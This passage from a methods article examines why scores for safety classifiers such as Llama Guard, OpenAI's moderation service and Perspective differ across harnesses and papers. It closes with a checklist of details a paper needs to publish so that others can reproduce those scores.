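Both set-ups used the same weights but ran the model with different software. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that the two set-ups can label identical items differently, but they don't identify which setting is responsible. A later run of the internal harness reproduced 18 summary scores to ten decimal places. That repeatability is useful for finding bugs, but it doesn't ensure that someone else's harness will produce the same scores.

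An 8.5-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between guard models in published rankings. It comes from a single set with few harmful items, so it isn't typical of how much a change of harness affects scores. Still, it suggests that small leads may be unreliable when the scores come from different harnesses.

### Moderation services that change

Researchers can't keep a copy of a hosted service the way they can keep a model's weights. The papers that tested Llama Guard on ToxicChat also tested OpenAI's moderation service, whose AUPRC was 0.588 in Meta's paper, 0.604 in *GradSafe* and 0.631 in the study by Hu and colleagues. Perspective's AUPRC was lower in *GradSafe* (0.487) than in Meta's paper (0.532).

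All of these tests used the highest score across the service's categories. The differences might come from updates to the services or from different versions of ToxicChat, and it is probably too late to find out which. Meta's paper and *GradSafe* report 11 categories for OpenAI's service, while Hu and colleagues report 18.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version of Perspective to rescore the toxicity of the language models in HELM, a public benchmark. The ranking of the models changed. When a new model's Perspective scores are compared with older published ones, an apparent improvement may therefore be due to an update to Perspective.

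After Perspective closes at the end of 2026, researchers won't be able to rerun it. Datasets labeled with it, such as RealToxicityPrompts, will keep their labels, but nobody will be able to label new text the same way.

### What a paper needs to publish

Artificial Analysis and OpenAI both tested gpt-oss-safeguard, but only Artificial Analysis published the policy it gave the model, so others can reuse it and check it for gaps. OpenAI used internal policies on its moderation dataset. The dataset and the model's weights are public, but outsiders can't reproduce the F1 of 82.9% without those policies. If someone wrote a new policy and got 75%, it would be hard to tell whether the policy, the harness or an error in the original score caused the difference.

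The most useful thing to publish is the model's full output for every item, along with the logits for the verdict words. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* recommends keeping the generated text so that others can rescore it with a different parsing rule. With the logits, they could also change the threshold, the score formula or the AUPRC tool without rerunning the model. Two teams could also find the items on which they disagree, which is necessary for resolving the ToxicChat scores for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard.

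For someone else to repeat a score from the beginning, a paper should give:

- the complete input for one item, including the policy, the template and any empty messages
- the dataset's version and split, the items left out, and the label that counts as unsafe
- whether each text went in the prompt slot or the response slot
- the formula for the unsafe score and the position of the token it uses
- the threshold, and whether the researchers chose it using the test data
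- the number of unreadable outputs and how they affected the score
- the exact model version, number format and serving software, or the test dates for a hosted service
- the tool and method used to calculate AUPRC
- the source of every score copied from another paper
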